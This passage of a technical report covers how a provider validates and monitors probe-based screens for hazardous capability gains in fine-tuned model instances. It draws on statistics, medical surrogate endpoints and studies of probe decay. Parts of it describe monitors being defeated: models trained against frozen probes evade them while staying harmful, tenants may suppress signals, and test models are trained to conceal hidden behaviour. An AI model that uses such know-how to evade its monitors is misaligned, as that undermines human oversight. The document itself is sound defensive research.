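The provider could concentrate its tests on instances just below the threshold, where it would expect most misses. This makes it more likely to find one but weakens the guarantee. Suppose it tests 200 of the 483 instances nearest the threshold and 100 of the other 9,000, and again finds nothing. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 percent for the 9,000, or 270 hazardous instances. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that the ideal plan would test only the cases that turn out to be defective, which nobody can identify in advance. A second signal with different blind spots may be a better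 guide to the misses than closeness to the first signal's threshold. For example, if the first signal uses only the weights, the second could use the memory store.

A clean result also depends on how hard the evaluators tried. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators searched for adverse effects when a drug trial records no harm. In a full test, an evaluator who gives up early could record a hazardous instance as harmless, and the rule of three does not account for this error.

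### How a correlation goes wrong

Estimating the correlation between the screen and the full test takes far fewer hazardous instances than estimating sensitivity, because every fully tested instance contributes to the correlation. But the correlation is not enough on its own, because it is a weak guide to rare cases and the measured value can be far from the true one.

The first distortion, restricted range, occurs when the provider tests only instances with high signals. Their signals are all similar, so differences in the signal explain little of the remaining variation in scores. Under the normal model, a true correlation of 0.8 would look like 0.42 among the top 3 percent of instances. Thorndike's formula, which Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set out, recovers the original:

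ρ = kr/√(1 + r²(k² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the tested instances, and k is the signal's standard deviation across the fleet divided by its standard deviation among the tested instances. In this example k is 2.87, and the formula recovers the fleet-wide correlation of 0.8 from the measured 0.42. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear, with equal scatter at every signal level. A provider that tests only the top 3 percent can't check this, because it has no full-test results for the rest. If it tests only the instances with the highest and lowest signals, k is below 1 and the measured correlation is too high instead of too low.

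Selecting on the sum of two signals can also make a signal look less predictive than it is. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated a medical school that admits the top fifth of applicants by the sum of an entrance test and school grades. Test scores and grades were uncorrelated among all applicants but had a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone with a low score on one needed a high score on the other. The entrance test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants and 0.37 among those admitted. Similarly, a provider that flags instances by the sum of two signals and then validates each signal on the flagged group could discard a good one.

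Thorndike's formulas are for outcomes measured on a scale. When the outcome is either hazardous or harmless, Pfaffel and colleagues got more accurate results by filling in the missing outcomes many times with plausible values and averaging the answers. The method became less accurate as the selected share shrank, so it may not help much when a provider tests 3 percent of its fleet. Testing a random sample from every part of the signal's range avoids the problem.

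Noise in the full test also lowers the correlation. If R is the share of the variance in measured gains that reflects true gains, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √R

Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points and the full test adds an error of 3 points. R is then 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64, and a true correlation of 0.75 appears as 0.60. The provider can estimate R by running the full test twice on some instances and correlating the two sets of results. A similar formula corrects for noise in the signal, but the provider shouldn't use it to predict how the screen will perform, because the screen will use the noisy signal.

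The third distortion comes from counting related instances as if they were independent, which makes the correlation look more certain than it is. Suppose the provider tests 60 instances, five from each of 12 tenants, and each tenant's instances have trained on nearly the same data. The effective number of instances is roughly

n/(1 + (m − 1)ab)

where m is the number per tenant, and a and b measure how alike one tenant's instances are in signal and in score, from 0 to 1. If both are 0.9, the 60 instances are worth about 14. For a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent interval widens from between 0.28 and 0.67 to between −0.04 and 0.81, which includes no relationship at all. Successive versions of one instance raise the same problem. In the study of trait monitoring by Nghiem and colleagues, for example, the 468 test checkpoints came from only 36 training runs. If the provider uses some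 instances to train a predictor and others to test it, it should keep all of a tenant's instances on the same side.

A special case of relatedness can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a provider validates a signal on nine instances of three base models.

| Base model | Signals of its three instances | Full-test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1, 2, 3 | 22, 20, 18 |
| Medium | 11, 12, 13 | 42, 40, 38 |
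| Large | 21, 22, 23 | 62, 60, 58 |

Across all nine instances, the correlation is 0.98. Among instances of the same base model it is −1, so in a fleet built on any one base model, the screen would flag the least capable instances first. The provider can avoid this mistake by subtracting each base model's average signal and average score before calculating the correlation.

### Does the signal track change?

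Medical researchers have long faced a version of this problem. A cancer trial that measures survival can take many years, so they would like to replace survival with an earlier measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, such as the time until the tumour grows. A surrogate can correlate well with survival because healthier patients do better on both, yet still be weak evidence of whether a particular drug prolongs life.

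Prentice gave the first formal definition in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the outcome that matters. For a provider, the treatment is the adaptation, the surrogate is the signal and the outcome is the full-test score. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists four conditions that researchers check in practice, which for a provider become:

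- Adaptation changes the full-test score.
- Adaptation changes the signal.
- The signal and the score correlate.
- Once the signal is known, the kind of adaptation has no further effect on the score.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A signal fails it if, for example, among instances with a signal of 40, the fine-tuned ones average 45 on the full test and the ones with memory average 60.

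This condition is also hard to verify. A study may find no further effect simply because it is too small. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes this lack of statistical power as a main difficulty with Prentice's approach. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggested that the definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding good surrogates.

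In 2000, Buyse and other statisticians proposed pooling many trials and calculating two figures. The individual-level R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome from patient to patient. The trial-level R² measures how well a treatment's average effect on the surrogate predicts its average effect on the outcome. According to British guidance that Weir and Taylor quote, patient-level association alone isn't enough, particularly if it comes from a single trial.

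A provider could treat each kind of adaptation as a trial. For example, it could adapt copies of the base model in four ways and measure the average changes.

| Adaptation | Rise in signal | Rise in full-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on contracts | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on laboratory protocols | 4 | 3 |
| Memory of laboratory work | 1 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 6 | 1 |

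The signal might rank the instances within each row perfectly, but its correlation with the full test across the rows is about −0.25, so the provider couldn't use it to compare a fine-tuned instance with one that has memory. The provider could set a separate threshold for each kind of adaptation, but it would then need a validation sample for each kind.

If every instance in a fleet is adapted from the same base model, a signal that correlates with capability correlates equally well with capability gain, because subtracting the same base score from every instance doesn't change the correlation. The distinction between capability and gain matters when a fleet contains several base models, or when the provider wants to know how much an instance has gained since its last test. In those cases, the provider should correlate the change in the signal with the change in the full test score.

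Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers conclude that the treatment affects the real outcome. Suppose the predicted rise in full-test score is 0.8 times the rise in the signal, give or take 2 points. A drug developer who wants to be sure of some benefit would need a signal rise above 2.5. A provider instead needs to be sure that the full-test score hasn't risen too much. If a gain of 3 points would be dangerous, the provider can rule it out only when the signal has risen by less than 1.25, since 0.8 × 1.25 + 2 = 3.

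Four kinds of adaptation are far too few to estimate a trial-level relationship. Twenty kinds with 15 instances each would use all 300 of a year's full tests. Ordinary tenants would supply few instances with large gains, so the provider would have to create some itself.

### Training test models on purpose

Safety researchers often train models to have a known flaw and then check whether a detection method finds it. These models are called "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a varied set of them, which were also trained to avoid disclosing their hidden behaviour when asked, because otherwise it would be too easy to detect.

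A provider could do the same with a safe stand-in for a hazardous ability, such as teaching instances a difficult laboratory technique for a harmless microbe or how to break into a computer system that exists nowhere else. It would then need a full test of the stand-in, with the same serious effort to draw out each instance's best performance. This would produce as many positive cases as the provider could pay for without creating a dangerous model.

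The weakness is that detection depends heavily on how the test models were trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each to show one of three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and two base models, and adjusted the training so that models meant to show the same behaviour did so about equally often. One detection method used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This method led to the behaviour being correctly identified 41 percent of the time for these models, but only 16 percent of the time for models that had learned the behaviour by imitating one of them.

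No training method was consistently the easiest to detect, and the ranking changed between behaviours and between base models. Mixing in unrelated data had hidden the traces of fine-tuning in the work of Minder and colleagues, but it had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered detection in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data had little effect, which suggests that extra models trained with the same recipe add little information.

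Suppose a provider's screen catches all 60 of its test models. If the 60 results were independent, the rule of three would put the screen's sensitivity above 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But if the models came from six recipes, and the screen always catches all or none of the models from a recipe, the provider has only six independent results. It can then be 95 percent confident only that the screen catches at least 61 percent of recipes like these, and the tenants' methods may be quite different.

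Test models can also be damaged. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The models kept 86 percent of their base model's score for conversation, but only 47 percent on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. The paper also found that, across 19 of the models made by Szablewski and colleagues, a method that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A signal could therefore do worse on damaged test models than on a tenant's working instance. It could also do better if narrow training leaves an unnaturally clear trace.

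To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend moving the trained model part of the way back towards its base:

new weights = base weights + q × (trained weights − base weights)

where q is between 0 and 1. A provider might be tempted to use several values of q to create instances with small, medium and large gains. That would be a misleading test of any signal based on the size of the weight change, since the size would rise in exact proportion to q.

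All of these models had planted behaviours, and learning an ability may change a model differently. Planted instances are most useful for finding faults in a screen before the provider pays for real validation. The provider should leave them out of the reported sensitivity, as Mohl and colleagues did with the artificial flaws they used to develop their scanners.

### Prediction-powered inference

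Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements to estimate an average. The provider first turns each instance's signal into a predicted full-test result. It then calculates

estimate = average prediction for all instances + average of (actual − predicted) for the tested ones

Suppose the average predicted gain across the fleet is 3.0 points. Among 300 instances chosen at random for the full test, the average predicted gain is 2.8 points and the average actual gain is 4.1. The predictions are 1.3 points too low on average, so the corrected estimate for the fleet is 3.0 + 1.3 = 4.3 points. If the provider chooses the tested instances at random and doesn't use their results to build the predictor, this estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are.

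*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method is equivalent to the difference estimator, an older method from survey statistics. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a weight estimated from the tested instances, with a weight of zero ignoring the predictions. This weighting makes PPI++ equivalent to the regression estimators used in double sampling.

PPI++'s developers wrote that it always improves on the accurate measurements alone, but their proof assumed a large sample. Mani and colleagues showed that in a small sample, errors in estimating the weight can do more harm than the predictions do good. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds

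1/√(n − 2)

Almost any useful signal would meet the minimum of 0.06 with 300 full tests, but the minimum rises to 0.24 with only 20. Using the same results to set the weight and to calculate the margin of error also tends to make the margin too small.

For counting rare hazardous instances, the basic method can be worse than having no signal. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance when both measurements are yes or no:

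variance = p(1 − p)/N + (e − (θ − p)²)/n

Here N is the number of instances screened, n the number fully tested, p the share flagged, θ the share hazardous and e the share the screen misclassifies. For the fleet, p is 0.0517, θ is 0.002 and e is 0.0501. With 300 random full tests, the standard error is about 128 instances, compared with about 25 from the same tests without the screen. The error is larger with the screen because the method counts every flagged instance as certainly hazardous, when only 18 in 517 are.

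Calibration fixes this by converting each signal into a realistic probability. If the provider counts a flag as a 3.5 percent chance of hazard, the standard error falls back to about 25. It hardly falls further because the correlation between flags and hazard is only 0.17. Choosing more flagged instances for the full test, as Neyman's method does, reduces the error much more. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of mathematics problems, using 100 known results to calibrate an automated evaluator's scores cut the average squared error of its predictions from 0.468 to 0.202.

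A provider may also have a predictor built for a different base model or group of tenants. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) adapt such a predictor using a small number of new accurate measurements. They split these measurements into groups, fit a correction on all but one group, and measure the corrected predictor's errors on the group left out. They repeat this for each group, so no measurement is used to check a correction it helped to fit.

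In one experiment, a model trained on bicycle rentals from 2011 predicted hourly rentals in 2012. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual numbers, but they averaged 150 an hour when the true average was 235. A provider that checked only the correlation would have missed this error. With 100 known values from 2012, PPI++ reduced the squared error to 21 percent of what those values gave alone, and transfer calibration reduced it to 14 percent.

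Vadlamani and colleagues found much smaller gains when they ranked chatbots from human votes. With 500 votes, one calibrated version did 6 percent worse than using the votes alone. Another version, which can fall back on the original predictions, did about 4 percent better. They prove that the second version does no harm in large samples only. With fewer votes, it also became unstable. A provider with 300 full tests spread over several kinds of adaptation should compare any calibrated estimate with the plain average of its full tests.

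The provider should also settle its sampling plan before it starts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying these methods to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases researchers measure next. Testing more instances from the same tenant after finding a hazardous one is a sensible way to search, but the ordinary formulas no longer apply. The simplest solution is to keep a random validation sample separate from the search and calculate the estimates only from that sample.

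## Why does a signal stop predicting as models keep learning, and how is that noticed?

A validation study measures how well a signal worked when the provider drew the sample. After that, tenants keep training their instances and the provider changes its software and base models, so the signal can decay although nobody has altered it. There are five main causes:

- Internal representations move. Fine-tuning changes which activations go with a subject, and a probe trained earlier still uses the old ones.
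- Instances leave the range used for validation. The provider validated the signal on instances with up to 50 million training tokens, and a tenant now trains on 5 billion.
- A new route of adaptation bypasses the signal. Tenants switch from fine-tuning to memory, and a signal based on weight changes stays at zero.
- The provider replaces the base model, and the old signal no longer fits the new model's weights and activations.
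- Training or customers come to optimise the signal. For example, engineers pick the training recipe that sets off the fewest flags.

### How often probes go stale

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest test of the first cause. Duan trained four kinds of probe on two open models, Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), with one kind each for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways and measured the probes' AUC again.

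Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. Six used LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal information. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate file and merged into the weights. The twelfth update, QLoRA, trained an adapter on a quantized model. With six layers and five versions of each probe, there were 2,520 combinations, or cells, excluding quantized versions of Gemma that weren't publicly available.

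| Update | Cells | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 percent of cells, compared with 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for refusals. Duan suggests that the personal-information probes depend on fine details of the text, and that some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled those details. If so, the biotechnology company's training on viruses could do the most damage to a virology probe, the one the provider needs most. But this doesn't always happen, since training on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable.

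The updated model usually still contained the information. In 42 cells that Duan checked, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. The 2,520 cells provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would, because they come from only two models and because the separate and merged adapters caused large drops in almost exactly the same cells.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, partly replicated the result on two Qwen2.5 models. Quantization lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by less than 4 points, and fine-tuning on refusals lowered it by about 5 to 10 points. Their probes used the same prompt collection as Duan's refusal probes, so the stability Duan found may not be general.

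Other probes have kept working after heavier training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to versions that developers had trained as chat assistants or on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 across two sets of prompts. A linear probe uses only one direction, so movement at right angles to that direction doesn't affect it. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC, so a provider can't judge whether a probe still works by measuring how far the activations have moved. The capability probes of Liu, Lun and colleagues also kept working across later checkpoints of the same model.

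Some stages of training change representations much more than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across OLMo's training stages. The directions after three later stages were almost identical, with a cosine of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. The raw model's direction had a cosine with these of only 0.72 at 7 billion weights and 0.83 at 32 billion. Duan's probes went stale even though the models were already finished assistants. Tenants usually start from a finished assistant too, which might make their probes less likely to go stale but doesn't rule it out.

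Even a probe that keeps its accuracy can stop predicting what the model does. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59 to 51 percent, while the accuracy of a refitted probe for that information showed no clear trend. The model still appeared to hold the information but used it less. A provider that monitored only the probe would have missed the drop in recall.

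### Realignment without labels

Duan repaired stale probes by translating the new activations back into the old ones. The method, called realignment, has three steps:

1. Run the same prompts through the original and updated models and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix A that turns each new set of activations into something close to the old set for the same prompt.
3. Apply A to the updated model's activations and give the result to the original probe.

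Suppose a probe uses only the first of two activations and flags a prompt when that activation is above 2. In the original model, a harmful prompt gives (3, 1) and a harmless one gives (1, 1). Fine-tuning swaps the two activations, so the harmful prompt now gives (1, 3) and the probe misses it. The matrix A swaps them back. Fitting A doesn't require labeling the prompts as harmful or harmless, only matching each prompt's new activations with its old ones.

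Duan tried this on 216 cells, of which 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUC or raising the AUC above 0.70. The results were often much better. For example, the personal-information probes returned to an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Shuffling the pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the pairs correctly.

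These probes classify content, so the result applies to capability signals only by analogy. The provider can reuse the label on a harmful request, such as one for help with a weapon, because the request remains harmful whichever model processes it, but whether an instance can solve a problem may change with every update. Realignment also uses a matrix fitted to undo all movement in the activations. If the biotechnology company's instance has learned virology, some of that movement may be the gain that the provider wants to detect, and the matrix could hide it. The provider would have to test realignment on instances with known gains before trusting it.

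### Thresholds can fail while rankings survive

AUC compares scores with each other, so it doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount, but the number of scores above a fixed threshold can change a lot. In Duan's study, the AUC of the high-stakes probes fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of positive cases they caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

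In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) took probes that detect harmful requests and set their thresholds so that they flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts. They then replaced the models with later public versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 combinations of update and dataset, and fell by more than half in one. None of these probes would have counted as stale under Duan's AUC criteria.

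In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. A similar failure in the fleet would raise false alarms from about 100 to 1,500, five times the provider's annual budget of 300 full tests. In the case where false alarms fell, the probe's detection rate dropped from 74 to 37 percent while the AUC stayed at about 0.97. A provider might welcome the drop in false alarms without realising that the screen was also missing more true positives.

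Realignment often didn't fix the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted the matrix in two ways. The false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one method, and in 13 with the other, which allowed only rotations and reflections. Resetting the threshold directly was simpler and worked better. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold that flagged 1 percent of them. This returned the average false-alarm rate to within 2 percent of its target in all nine cases where they tried it, but it doesn't restore lost detection. After the worst update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 40 percent originally.

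Doctors have seen the same pattern in models that predict patients' risks. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 10 percent risk, about 10 percent have the event. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes models that predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. Over nine years, their AUC stayed at around 0.75, but their calibration worsened as they increasingly overestimated the risk. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. Early in a study of British and Irish patients, it predicted an average risk of 5.6 percent, and 4.1 percent died. By the end, it predicted 7.6 percent, and 2.8 percent died.

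Poor calibration matters to a provider that uses predicted risk to decide which instances to test. If its threshold is a 2 percent chance of hazard and its predictions are as inflated as EuroSCORE's became, it will run full tests on instances with a true risk of only 0.7 percent. If the predictions are too low, it will skip instances it should test.

### New instances, new routes and new base models

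A threshold can also fail without any change to the model. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in one collection but only 19 to 34 percent in another, because the second collection's prompts received lower scores. A provider can check for this by comparing each new instance with the validation sample. If the instance has far more training data, a much larger memory or an unfamiliar subject, the provider should treat its signal as unvalidated.

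A signal can become less sensitive when tenants adopt a new route of adaptation, even if it stays as accurate on older routes. For example, if tenants switch from fine-tuning to memory, a signal based on weight changes will miss the gains they make through memory, but a check limited to fine-tuned instances will show no decline. The provider can at least record which routes each tenant uses and notice when a new one becomes common.

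Replacing the base model can make a probe useless at once. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations. The probes did no better than chance because the two models had learned different internal representations. Bakker and Louizos then trained probes on the angles between each text's activations and those of several hundred shared example texts. These angles have a similar meaning in different models, so many of the new probes also worked in another model.

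After a model had written 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, the most relevant probe predicted whether the solution would be correct. Probes trained on other models averaged an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the model being tested. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, however, a transferred probe had an AUC of 0.52, while one trained on that model reached about 0.78. A provider that changes its base model should therefore draw a new validation sample, even if it uses a method designed to transfer.

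### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people or a training process optimize for it. This can happen by accident. Suppose engineers try ten training recipes, each of which raises capability by 5 points, and the signal measures the gain with a typical error of 2 points. If they choose the recipe with the lowest signal, its reading will average about 1.9 points because they have selected the largest underestimate, but the resulting instance is as capable as the others. A tenant may also keep its signal low on purpose, which is a reason not to rely on a single signal.

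*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) puts much stronger pressure on probes. It trains models to produce activations that a probe for harmfulness classes as harmless, and compares three ways of handling the probe:

- A frozen probe never changes. The models soon satisfied it completely but continued to give harmful help, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. All their activations had shifted to the harmless side of the probe's fixed boundary.
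- An updated probe trains a little more after each change to the model. These probes turned by up to about 90 degrees to follow the activations, and the models became much less harmful.
- A retrained probe starts from scratch after each change. The results were similar to those with updated probes.

After training with a single linear probe, a fresh probe could still separate harmful from harmless text with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90, regardless of the method used. As in Duan's study, the information was still there, but the frozen probe no longer detected it. Refitting the probe to the current activations mattered more than whether it started from scratch.

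Updating took little effort here because the researchers could reuse the same 1,500 labelled texts each time. A provider would have to rerun the questions on the changed instances to update a capability probe, and would need new full-test results to update a signal that predicts the full test.

### How to notice decay

The most direct check is to keep giving the full test to a random sample of unflagged instances. Suppose the provider sets aside 100 of its 300 annual tests for this, or 25 a quarter. If a new route of adaptation produced 200 hazardous instances that the screen didn't flag, the provider would have a 41 percent chance each quarter of finding at least one, and would wait about two and a half quarters on average to find the first. If the screen missed only 6, the average wait would be about 16 years.

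The provider should also keep fixed reference instances, which are stored copies whose weights and memory don't change and whose full-test results are known. If their signals change, the cause must be the measurement, such as new software. Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of processor. The activations differed slightly at 16 of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3 percent. Reference instances can't show that tenants have begun to learn in new ways, because the references don't learn.

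A control chart helps to separate real changes from noise. Each quarter, the provider calculates the average difference between the actual and predicted full-test scores of its 25 randomly chosen instances. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the average is

6/√25 = 1.2 points

The provider investigates when the average is more than three standard errors, or 3.6 points, from zero. If the signal begins to underestimate every instance by 3 points, the average will take about three quarters, on average, to cross this limit. But if it underestimates 100 of the 10,000 instances by 30 points each, the fleet's average error changes by only 0.3 points and will probably stay within the limit.

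The false-alarm rate gives a faster warning, because it doesn't require any new full tests. Shire and Kim estimate it from the average and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, so about 1 percent are above it. After an update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The threshold is now

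(2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 ≈ 1.53

standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 6.4 percent are above it. Across many layers, this check caught 92 percent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90 percent of the others. A check based on AUC caught 2 percent. Simply counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate.

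A provider could run the same check on stored harmless instances, or plot how many instances the screen flags each month. A jump in that number doesn't always mean the signal has become less predictive, since the fleet may have become more capable.

### Waiting for a fall from 90 to 70 percent

Sensitivity is much harder to track, because only hazardous instances provide information about it. One suitable sequential test is a cumulative-sum chart. The provider starts at zero, adds 4 points for each hazardous instance that the screen missed and subtracts 1 for each one it caught, but never goes below zero. It raises the alarm at 12 points. The average change per hazardous instance, ignoring the floor at zero, is

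at 90 percent sensitivity: 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5

at 70 percent sensitivity: 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.5

If sensitivity has fallen to 70 percent, the alarm comes after about 19 hazardous instances on average. If it is still 90 percent, a false alarm comes about once every 350 hazardous instances. To avoid verification bias, the provider has to find these instances independently of the signal.

Suppose the provider spends its entire budget on random full tests, or 75 a quarter.

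| Source of hazardous instances | Number per quarter | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests, 0.2% of the fleet hazardous | 0.15 | 125 quarters (31 years) |
| Random tests, 2% of the fleet hazardous | 1.5 | 13 quarters (about 3 years) |
| Five new test models each quarter | 5 | 4 quarters |

At the hazard rate assumed for this fleet, a fall in the signal's sensitivity from 90 to 70 percent would effectively go unnoticed. Combining tests of flagged and unflagged instances, weighted by the share of each group tested, is more efficient but can't make up for having so few hazardous instances. The only quick option in the table is to train new test models on a safe stand-in ability. These models would need to be trained with the same methods current tenants use, or the chart would track the signal's sensitivity to outdated kinds of adaptation.

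### Calendar, event or prediction

The best evidence on how often to update a predictor comes from medicine. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares several schedules over five years. Weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining gave similar results, but without updates the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 and its calibration error almost quadrupled. With weekly retraining, the AUC fell only to 0.838 and calibration improved. However, a hospital soon learns whether each child was admitted, while a provider has to pay $20,000 for each result.

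Unnecessary updates can do harm. In a simulation where the true risk stayed constant, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that updated models were slightly worse calibrated than one left alone, presumably because each update fitted some noise. Small corrections are also safer than rebuilding the whole model. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* finds that any updating beat none, and that refitting never beat simple recalibration and often needed much more data. For a provider, recalibration could mean estimating only two numbers, a and b:

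new predicted gain = a + b × old predicted gain

The simplest way to time these checks is to follow a fixed schedule. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, recommends considering at least once a year whether a tool needs another assessment, and more often if an error could seriously harm patients. A fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but a signal that fails soon after one check could go unnoticed until the next.

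An event rule responds to changes. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for hospitalised COVID-19 patients that checked their calibration on the latest 2,000 patients and updated only when the error passed a threshold. They stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic. At 300 full tests a year, a provider would need almost seven years to collect 2,000 results, so it needs triggers it can observe without full tests, such as a new base model, a new training method, a software change or a jump in the number of flags.

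Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning. In a fleet where tenants fine-tune instances every day, this would mean revalidating constantly, so the provider should apply the rule to kinds of adaptation rather than single instances, and track each kind separately. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes current medical practice as monitoring one shared model across the whole patient population. A similar fleet-wide average could look stable while the signal failed for instances with memory.

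When an event sets off an alarm, the provider should find the cause before changing the signal. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option to consider after an investigation. If new software has shifted every score, a new threshold may be enough. If tenants have moved to memory, the provider needs a different signal. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues for continuous monitoring to shorten the time between seeing a problem and correcting it.

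The third approach is to predict which signals will go stale and check those first. Duan trained a program to do this using facts available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the probe's original accuracy and the arrangement of the activations. On a family of updates left out of training, the program's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. On a new model, it did only slightly better than the table, at 0.67 against 0.64. When 30 percent of the cells could be rechecked, using the program to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did.

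| Rule | When the provider revalidates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | After a fixed interval | Can leave a failed signal in use until the next date |
| Event | After a change in models, methods or flag rates | Misses gradual changes that set off no trigger |
| Predicted staleness | When a program expects a large drop | Needs many past failures to learn from |

No provider yet has a large record of capability signals that failed, so a program like Duan's would have little to train on. Duan also regards the program as a way to set priorities, not as a replacement for measuring again. For now, the provider would do best to revalidate after important events and check yearly for gradual changes. It could start recording every failure and the kind of adaptation involved, so that it can eventually predict failures.
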